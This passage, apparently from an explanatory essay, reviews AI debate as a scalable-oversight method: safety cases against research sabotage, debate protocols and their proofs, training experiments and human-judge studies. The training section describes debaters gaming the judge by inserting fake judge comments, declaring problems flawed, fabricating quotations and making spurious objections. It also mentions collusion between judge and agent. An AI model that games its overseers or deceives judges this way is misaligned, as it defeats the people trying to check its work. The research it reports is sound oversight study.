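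Easy questions don't guarantee a correct verdict, though. Buhl and colleagues worry that a debater could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument. For example, a debater might show that an experiment was "controlled", meaning that it had a comparison group, then argue elsewhere as if "controlled" meant that nothing else differed between the groups. A judge who sees only one part could answer correctly and still help a false conclusion win. This is a flaw in the protocol, so it is the auditor's job to find it.

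### What an auditor of debate would have to check

In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that developed it. Developers send the agent a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, and it returns something like a research paper. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is sabotage, such as a paper with false results. To prevent this, the developers use debate to train the agent to be honest, and continue the training while it is in use.

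The developers would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- The share of wrong answers stays small while the agent is in use.
- An agent with so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The claim about harm rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and one in a thousand is bad, so a run contains two bad actions on average. If sabotage takes 20 bad actions, it could happen in at most one run in ten, even if the agent concentrated all its bad actions in a few runs. If the bad actions were independent, sabotage would almost never happen. Both calculations assume that the agent can't carry a plan over from one run to the next, which is why Buhl and colleagues propose resetting the datacentre between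 runs.

The claim that good play means correct answers needs a mathematical proof. Since nobody can check the agent's hardest answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that pursues every argument and counterargument to the end and has a judge rule on each line. This procedure would take far too long to run. They ask for a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as the procedure would, and for a separate argument that those answers would be correct.

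An auditor who accepted the proof would still have a lot to check. The scheme's judges are simulations of human judges, so the developers need evidence that people make no large systematic errors on the relevant questions, and that the simulations reproduce human judgement faithfully. A judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. The developers also need evidence that training has reached the state the proof assumes. Buhl and colleagues believe exploration hacking is the main obstacle to this, but they call the belief mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank. They describe the whole argument as "not strong with current techniques".

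A simpler protocol might have a shorter proof, but it would not supply the missing facts about training and judges. This difficulty is not specific to debate. Bodkin and colleagues report that researchers have proposed a structure for safety cases based on AI control, which means containing a system that may be trying to subvert its safeguards. They also report that nobody has demonstrated such a safety case.

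### A safety board with two protocols

Suppose a safety board has to decide how to screen the actions that an AI system proposes. One option is an approval rule, under which a reviewer reads a short summary of each action and approves or rejects it. Every board member understands this rule, and trials with known answers show that reviewers let through one harmful action in five. The other option is a complex protocol that comes with a proof no board member can follow. The proof shows that the protocol lets through at most one harmful action in a hundred if certain assumptions hold.

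If the system proposes 1,000 actions and 50 of them are harmful, the approval rule lets through about ten of the harmful ones. The complex protocol lets through fewer than one on average if its assumptions hold, and at worst all 50 if they don't. Assuming that worst case, the board can expect less harm from the complex protocol only if it is at least 81% sure that the assumptions hold.

The members can't get that confidence by reading the proof, but they can rely on a proof checker such as Lean to verify that the guarantee follows from the assumptions, provided that independent experts confirm that the formal statement means what the designers say it means. They shouldn't rely on the designers' reputation. They can also ask for the assumptions in plain language, because a member who can't follow a line of the proof can still understand "the two debaters are equally able" and ask engineers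 to test it.

The board can also try out the complex protocol on cases with known answers, as it did with the approval rule. If the protocol does well, that is a reason to use it even without the proof. But the board needs the protocol most for questions whose answers nobody knows. Trials can't cover those questions directly, but the proof does if its assumptions hold there too.

The board can understand the approval rule without knowing how well it works. The figure of one in five comes from trials, and it may not hold once the AI system has learned what kind of summary reviewers accept. Because the rule is simple, the members can foresee this problem themselves and watch for it. With the complex protocol, they depend on others to warn them when an assumption fails, so they would need experts who had no part in the design, and regular tests for as long as the protocol was in use.

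A preference for simplicity "other things being equal" can't settle the board's choice, because the two options have very different error rates. It would settle a choice between protocols with similar error rates and equally well-tested assumptions. Economists have also found settings in which simpler mechanisms are much worse in other ways. *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (2026) studies groups that choose between plans whose results depend on uncertain events. Many strategy-proof rules for such groups respect a unanimous preference, but the only obviously strategy-proof (OSP) rules among them are dictatorships, in which one member's preferences decide the outcome.

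## What debate protocols ask of the debaters

Every proof that honesty wins a debate relies on assumptions about the debaters. These may be that they have unlimited computing power, that they write out every step of their reasoning, or that one of them adapts to the other. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several versions of debate, mostly to remove an assumption that real AI systems could not meet. In each version, Alice defends an answer, Bob challenges it, and the judge only has to settle a small question at the end.

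### Perfect play

The 2018 theorem of Irving and colleagues assumes both debaters play perfectly. In a debate with one statement each, Alice needs a statement that no reply can defeat, and Bob needs a reply to whatever she says. With more turns, both have to think further ahead, working backwards from the end of the debate.

The prime-counting debate shows how uneven the debaters' work can be. If Alice knows the true counts, she can win by stating them, whatever Bob chooses. If her total is false, Bob may have to count the primes himself to find which half of the range she miscounted. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

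Debaters would also have to learn to debate well. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would settle on honest debate. But they noted that debaters that had become honest might forget how to answer lies, and then lose to one that began lying again by chance.

### Flaws that neither debater can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, with other people as judges. Barnes and Christiano fixed several problems with the rules but could not fix one they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

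*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example about prime numbers. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She splits the range up to its square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor.

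Alice and Bob can both run the test, so they know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which. Bob picks an interval, and Alice splits it into ten smaller ones. They need about 300 rounds of this to reach a single number, so Bob wins only if he guesses right every time.

If the number were prime, an honest Alice could make the same argument and Bob would fail in the same way, so the judge can't tell the two debates apart. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes points out that it is easy to avoid being fooled by obfuscated arguments if one ignores every argument that might be obfuscated. It is harder to avoid being fooled without also throwing out honest arguments.

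### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debate protocols that limit the work of the debaters as well as that of the judge. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her argument, her opponent Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob may have to check every step of a 10,000-step argument, but he never has to solve a harder problem than Alice did. The debater who is right always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

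This assumes that people would always give the same answer about a given step. The 2023 paper has another version for steps where they might disagree, and illustrates it with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose Alice leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. She has to predict what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say three in four. If Bob disputes her prediction, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to what she predicted.

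If Bob accepts the prediction, the debate continues as if one randomly chosen person had answered, with a three in four chance that the answer is "flawed". To stop either debater from rigging this draw, each supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole-number part, so the result is random as long as at least one debater chose their number at random.

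The guarantee here is weaker. The debater in the right wins at least 60% of the time, though taking the majority verdict of 101 debates would raise this to about 98%. The guarantee also requires that small errors in the predicted judgements not affect the conclusion too much. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. If errors in the predictions carry over to the conclusion one for one, the published formula gives about 20 million ratings to settle one disputed step. The proof only needed to show that some fixed number is enough, so a much smaller one may do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a slightly different version of this theorem, with different constants, in Lean.

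The bigger limitation is that Alice has to be able to write the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. An AI system might have good reasons for an answer but be unable to write them out this fully.

### Estimating instead of attacking

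In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, the prover, Alice, can leave most of her argument unwritten. She splits her claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, judges how likely each one is to be true. He does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.

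Alice earns a reward when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named, and Bob loses the same amount. In most rounds, the protocol tests Bob's estimate by comparing it with his estimates for the subclaims beneath it. In the last round, it compares his estimate with the judge's answer.

In the debate about the 600-digit number, Bob can say that each of the ten subclaims has a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the subclaim she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that subclaim in the same way, his next estimates are off by about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by lying.

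An honest Alice can guarantee herself a small reward whatever Bob does. If he gives false estimates, he eventually has to contradict himself or the judge. The possible reward grows each round, so Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses. This works only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion.

Bob's guarantee differs in that the strategy he needs may depend on Alice's. For every strategy she might use, he has one that keeps her from gaining on average by lying. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg arrangement, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Unlike a bidder in Vickrey's auction, Bob can't choose well without knowing how his opponent plays.

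The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and gives an upper bound on how much larger than Alice he needs to be, but it doesn't give developers a way to find him. It starts with a fixed Alice and a Bob who knows nothing, looks for a way Alice could tell his estimates from the truth, corrects them, and repeats. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure, because every step needs the true answers. The bound on Bob's size depends on the number of subclaims in each round, and includes a factor of 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

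Bob also needs roughly the same knowledge as Alice. Replying to a comment on the 2025 summary, Irving wrote that a much stronger Alice, or one very different from Bob, could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. Training one model to play both parts helps, but developers would have to check that it is enough.

Barnes praised the technical work but objected that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. The stability requirement rules out any long argument in which every step has to be right, including most mathematical proofs. An honest Alice who argued that a number was prime by ruling out factors one interval at a time would still lose. She would need a more robust argument, and nobody knows how often one exists.

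The original theorem was also wrong. Its definition of stability used the probability that each subclaim is true given the others, when it should have used the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the revised paper, dated July 2026. An auditor who relied on the first version would have trusted a faulty proof written by some of the leading researchers in the field.

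### Random checks

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published the protocol that aims to make honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. Its first author is Jiawei Li, not the economist Shengwu Li. The protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, and Jiawei Li and colleagues describe it as simpler to run and analyse.

Suppose the debaters agree that a modelling assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice lists 66 that she says do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of the 66 on her list do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking one that does not qualify.

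The judge may also be unable to decide whether a paper is correct, so Alice breaks that claim into smaller ones and Bob checks one of them at random. If this happens three times before the judge answers, a lie has at least a 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64, chance of reaching the judge, who will see it and rule against Alice.

A single run therefore misses most lies, but Alice has to win every run. The chance of catching a lie at least once in *n* runs is at least 1 − (63/64)ⁿ, which reaches 95% after about 190 runs. That is far less work than checking the full argument, which has 970,299 claims at the lowest level if each claim splits into 99 smaller ones. Repetition doesn't hurt an honest Alice, because she wins every time.

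An honest Alice would win every time only if the judge never made a mistake. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, she would have only about a 15% chance of winning 190 runs in a row. The theorem avoids this problem by treating the judge's answer as the truth.

The protocol also has to handle claims that rest on a bare majority. If Alice lists only 50 of the 99 papers, a single false entry is enough to make the conclusion wrong, and a random check would find it only one time in 50. With three levels of this kind, Bob would need about 375,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding the error. The protocol therefore limits how sensitive an argument may be to such errors, and Alice loses immediately if hers exceeds the limit.

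Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. For the list of 66 papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each paper can have a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. For the list of 50, each paper needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

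| Papers on Alice's list, out of 99 | False entries needed to overturn the claim | Sensitivity ρ | Result with a limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | debate continues |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | Alice loses |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | Alice loses |

Alice loses in the bottom two rows even if every paper on her list is sound. A designer could allow the list of 60 by raising the limit to about 5.5, but a three-level debate would then take about 500 runs instead of 190. Li and colleagues think the restriction is reasonable when the evidence depends on human judgement, since people should distrust a conclusion that one misjudged paper could reverse. The restriction doesn't suit a mathematical proof, which is supposed to fail if any step is wrong.

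Bob's role is simple enough that, for a majority vote like this one, an ordinary computer program with a random number generator could play it. He doesn't need to know which papers are unsound, or anything about how Alice chooses what to lie about. *How to Avoid Debate* removes the second debater and has a single AI system prove its answer to the judge. Li and colleagues say this works if the answer would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong, or if those judgements have a special algebraic structure.

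Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs with the same kind of argument if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. For an argument with three levels and a sensitivity of at least 4 at every step, any checker that reaches the right conclusion 95% of the time needs at least 58 human answers in the worst case. Their protocol needs up to about 190, one for each run.

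### Obvious dominance in a debate

The following analysis of how these protocols do on Li's test for obvious dominance is the writer's own. It assumes that the judge is reliable and that a debater gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. It considers only the debater who is right (Alice if her answer is true, Bob if it is false).

In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest Alice is certain to win, so she passes, as does a chess player who can force a win. She only has to find a true argument that stays within the sensitivity limit, and she doesn't have to think about Bob.

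Bob's case is harder because random checking isn't strictly a dominant strategy in the economists' sense, although Li and colleagues call it one. In a one-level debate, random checking may catch a lying Alice only a quarter of the time. If one particular paper on her list is unsound, a Bob who always checked that paper would catch her every time. With enough runs, though, random checking is very nearly dominant. After 191 runs, Bob wins at least 95% of the time against any lie, so no other strategy could improve his chances by more than five percentage points. After about 440 runs, the possible improvement is at most a tenth of a percentage point.

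A strategy that isn't dominant can't be obviously dominant, but how far Bob's random checking falls short depends on how the test treats chance. Li's definition counts random events as part of the circumstances, so it compares the worst result of random checking, where every check misses and Bob gets 0, with the best result of some other strategy, which is a win. If the test instead averages over the random draws, Bob gets at least 0.95 from random checking and can't get more than 1 from any other strategy, so random checking falls short by at most 0.05.

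Even this near miss requires Bob to commit to random checking before the first run, as a computer program would. If he could reconsider after losing every run but the last, random checking might give him only a 1/64 chance of winning, while some other choice might win for certain.

The 2018 protocol does better on the test than any of this. With a reliable judge and a fixed number of turns, the debater who is right can always force a win, so both Alice and Bob pass. Even in the debate over the 600-digit number, Bob can force a win by always naming the interval that contains the factor. He can't work out which interval that is, but the test doesn't account for this.

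| Protocol | Best guarantee for Alice when she is right | Best guarantee for Bob when he is right | Who passes Li's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | certain win, with unlimited computing power | certain win, with unlimited computing power | both |
| Doubly-efficient, consistent human answers | certain win | certain win | both |
| Doubly-efficient, varying human answers | 60% chance per debate | 60% chance per debate | neither |
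| Prover-estimator | small positive reward on average | lies earn little on average, if he adapts to Alice | neither |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | certain win, with a stable argument | 95% chance after 191 runs | Alice |

Prover-estimator debate fails for similar reasons, even though it isn't a win-or-lose game. An honest Alice facing a good Bob earns only a small reward, much less than a dishonest Alice could earn against a bad Bob.

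By this test, the 2018 protocol is simpler than the one Li and colleagues designed eight years later, but only the later one gives Bob a strategy he can carry out against an obfuscated argument. A pass shows only that the debater who is right doesn't have to predict the opponent's moves. As in chess, that debater may still be unable to work out its own.

### How much a protocol rewards the truth

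A measure with degrees is more useful than a yes-or-no test when the outcome depends partly on chance. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose one that they call the agent score difference. It compares how far the judge believes an AI system that argues for the true answer with how far the judge believes the same system when it argues for a false one:

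*agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).*

Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the case for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing the case for that one. The score is the difference log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. A score of zero means that a debater does as well by lying as by telling the truth.

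The usual alternative is to measure how often the judge reaches the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that this can be badly misleading. They give the example of a judge who believes any answer the AI system gives. Present models mostly give truthful answers to easy questions, so this judge would usually be right. But the judge would believe a lie as readily as the truth, so the agent score difference would be zero.

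The measure also shows how much repetition adds to the protocol of Li and colleagues, if we substitute Alice's chance of winning for the judge's belief. In a single three-level run, an honest Alice always wins and a lying Alice may win 63 times in 64, a difference of only 0.016 on this measure. Over 191 runs, the liar's chance falls to 5% and the difference rises to about 3. A developer who trained Alice on the results of single runs would therefore give her very little reason to stop lying, even though the protocol has a proof.

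Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and mostly stronger models arguing, some with a calculator. Debate scored highest, while consultancy scored below a baseline in which the judge answered without help. The experiment was small, and the researchers told the models which answer to defend. They measured how much honesty would be rewarded but did not test whether training on those rewards would make a model honest.

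### What debaters learn in training

The best evidence on that comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. One model played both debaters, Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a short critique. A weaker model then judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

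For comparison, they also trained Alice with the same judge but no Bob. She soon learned to fool the judge by writing in an authoritative tone, declaring problems flawed, and inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob. The fake comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge approved more and more of her answers while fewer of them were correct.

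With Bob in the game, Alice did not pick up the impersonation trick, and her accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Source of reward in training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Accuracy rose by only two points at its peak, but it didn't fall afterwards. That matters more than the size of the gain, because developers who use debate where nobody knows the answers can't tell when to stop training.

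Alice improved, but Bob did not become honest. His reward was highest when the judge rejected Alice's answer, whether or not it was right. Whether he was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to attack, he often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and he learned to complain about ambiguous wording in the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, he made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. The theorems guarantee a win for the debater who is right, but when Alice is right, Bob gains nothing by saying so.

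In early experiments without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules include restrictions like these. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which Alice's accuracy rose while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

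Kenton and colleagues found no clear sign of the instability that Irving and colleagues had feared. They had Alice play against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Both improved at first and then levelled off, without obvious cycling. These versions were close together in training, so the comparison could have missed a slower cycle.

They also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, sometimes clumsily, writing that she was supposed to be wrong. Training soon overrode the instruction, and she went back to solving the problems correctly, which was an easier way to win. The result is encouraging, but the test was mild, since a goal that comes from a prompt may be much easier to train away than one the model has already learned.

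Prover-estimator debate has done worse in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, as Alice and Bob, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Alice split the claim that a given answer was correct into subclaims, Bob estimated their probabilities, and larger models supplied the verdicts. Training ran for up to 100 rounds; Bob was updated every round and Alice every fifth round.

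Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates were all close to 50%.

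Guan and Hou conclude that training may not be able to find an equilibrium that exists in theory. They attribute the failure more to the protocol's structure than to the models' size, but their evidence doesn't clearly separate the two. Alice hardly changed during training and learned neither to be honest nor to exploit Bob, so the incentives had little effect. The debates were also short, and none tested obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

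The training also differed from the theory in that Bob learned from the larger models' verdicts on the subclaims, not from what he won or lost against Alice. A developer would not have such reliable verdicts on questions too hard to judge directly. Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the framework, and they suggest training Bob to make good estimates before he plays against Alice.

Their difficulties fit the concern that Bob has to keep adapting to an opponent who is also learning. Random checks don't require this adaptation, but Li and colleagues have only theoretical support for the claim that this would make training more stable.

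## What human judges can follow

A judge may rule for the wrong debater after misunderstanding the argument, perhaps because it was too technical. A judge who understands the argument can still apply the wrong rule, for instance by rewarding whoever made more good points. And a judge who knows the rules may not see why they favour the truth, and so may miss what a debater's silence implies. Most experiments record only whether the verdict was right, which doesn't show which of these mistakes a judge made.

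### The argument, the rules and the reason behind them

Irving and colleagues asked in 2018 whether people would understand debates between AIs. They imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. The other, Bob, defends the lemma, and they narrow their disagreement to one small step. By then both debaters accept three statements: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that these statements imply the free functor is unique.

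The judge can rule against the debater who disputes this step without knowing what a functor is. The step has the same form as the argument that if a town has one mayor, and a mayor has one eldest daughter, then only one person is the mayor's eldest daughter. The judge can't check the three accepted statements, though, and has to trust that one of the debaters would have attacked any that were false.

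Judges can find the rules harder to accept than the argument. In competitive debating, a side loses credit for every point it leaves unanswered. In the AI version, Alice only has to find a flaw in one of Bob's points, so that debates stay short. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this unintuitive. If Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, she should win, but the judge may still believe the moving one. A debater who changes position also loses. In the debate about holidays, Alice would lose if she dropped Alaska and suggested Hawaii, although a friend planning the same trip might welcome the idea.

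Kenton and colleagues gave their AI judge a rule that is just as easy to get wrong. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, but also reject any solution that relied on an advanced published result without proving it. An expert who recognised the result and knew it was true might well have accepted the solution.

A game by Irving and colleagues shows why a judge might also need to know the reason behind the rules. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. Each debater may reveal a single pixel. Suppose Alice says that a pixel is green because it belongs to the cat's eye. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he leaves it hidden, he effectively concedes that she is right. A judge who misses this will treat Alice's statement as an unsupported claim. Irving and colleagues played the game only informally, but they found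 it extremely difficult to lie when the players knew how to play.

Some failures would remain even if the judge fully understood the protocol. For example, the obfuscated arguments that defeated Barnes and Christiano's revised rules contain a flaw that even the debaters can't find.

### Questions about a story the judge can't read

The judge in the first debate experiment was a small program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. Irving and colleagues found that it named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to name a false digit in advance. The rule requiring this commitment partly made up for the program's lack of any understanding of debate.

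In two experiments from 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people hard questions about long texts, along with debates of one or two turns, and found that the debates did not improve their answers. Michael and colleagues later had more success with longer debates in which the debaters could see the text and the judge could not.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger study of this kind. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, which the judges could not read. Two AI debaters each defended one of two answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and software marked the quotations that were genuine.

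| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with the others' and who explained them well, so the judges were not typical members of the public. The task also suited debate, because a genuine quotation can settle a question about a story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, which suggests that the debaters were partly just supplying evidence. A judge overseeing a stronger AI system may have all the evidence and be unable to make sense of it.

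### Unfamiliar facts

Carro and colleagues hid no information from their judges and chose subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. A typical question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or only funded research into them and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Each person judged one session and answered the question before and after it.

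| Protocol | Judges | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. The debates moved people towards the truth, since 35% of judges who began with the wrong answer changed their minds, compared with 11% of those who began with the right one. Guessing again could also have raised accuracy, because the judges started below 50%, but it would have changed right and wrong answers at similar rates. The consultant, who argued for the false answer in half the sessions, moved people about equally towards and away from the right answer. It also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

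About two in five judges were still wrong after a debate. The groups were also small enough that the difference between the final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, could be due to chance. How people changed their minds is better evidence for debate.

Irving and colleagues had worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. In Carro's experiment, 45 of the debate judges held a false belief about the general topic, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate raised the number of these judges who answered correctly from 9 to 20, but most still got the question wrong.

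Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people a different question on the same topic after the debate, to see whether what they had learned carried over. The share of right answers was 50.6% before and 58.4% after. They conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, but the result was not significantly better than guessing. It was close to the result for the original question, but the uncertainty range for the difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

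AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models had already met many of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate. The difference between human and AI judges may therefore reflect what each judge already knew more than how well each can follow a debate.

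Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. Carro and colleagues tried this with groups of three human judges who had read the same debate. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65%. Some of the same judges then discussed the debate with one another in a chat room. Among everyone who took part in these discussions, 63% were right beforehand and 62% afterwards. Counting votes, the simplest way to combine human judgements, therefore did at least as well as discussion.

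### Detective stories and debating tricks

Carro's debaters were trying to win, but nobody had told them to use particular tricks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side is made to use them. The researchers generated 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to facts from its opening. They rewrote the speeches of the culprit's accuser in half of these debates and those of the other side in the rest.

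Each of 369 people judged one debate without reading the story. Rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues had regenerated any rewritten debate that failed to sway at least one of six AI judges, so bad rhetoric that hasn't been filtered this way may have a smaller effect.

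The judges did little better than chance, with or without the tricks. They chose the right side in about 52% of all the debates and about 51% of those without tricks. The task was hard by design, because the innocent suspect in each debate was the one whom readers of the original story most often blamed. Still, both debaters had the full story, and the one arguing for the right side had no visible advantage.

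Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, but the order never varied within a story. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could equally come from the stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the truthful side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two.

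The 30% of judges who could later say which side had used a trick were less likely to have voted for that side, but they were no better at finding the culprit. The most confident judges were right less than half the time. In Carro's experiments, by contrast, judges whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. A developer who planned to keep only confident verdicts would first need to check which kind of task the judges faced.

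### Trusting a model that is usually right

In those experiments the judge had no reason to favour either side in advance. But a person overseeing a real system usually knows the system's answer and that the system is most often right. This makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. It also makes confirmation bias more likely, which is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

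Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested judges in this position. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave their own answer, questioned an AI model that they knew was right most of the time, and could then change their answer. For every participant, the model answered three of the four questions correctly.

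People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Before talking to the model, half of them read its arguments for both possible answers, somewhat like a one-round debate. This group scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, because people who had read them were less inclined to defer to it. That finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

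The second study gave people far more time. It followed 106 freelancers who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a checklist written by GPT-4. Those with the checklist scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%.

Both groups ended their research more confident in the model's answer than when they began, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. One question asked for the Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. Someone who looked up "funeral" and confirmed the model's translation of it would have learned nothing about the word for "cry", which was the one in dispute.

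The lists may have failed because they were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a beginner. But ten other people who worked without AI help also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had it. A checklist is about as simple as an oversight aid can be, and this one had no measurable benefit.

Earlier results were more encouraging. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the chatbot for longer did worse. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, so it will stop working as models learn more.

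### An adviser that has to lie half the time

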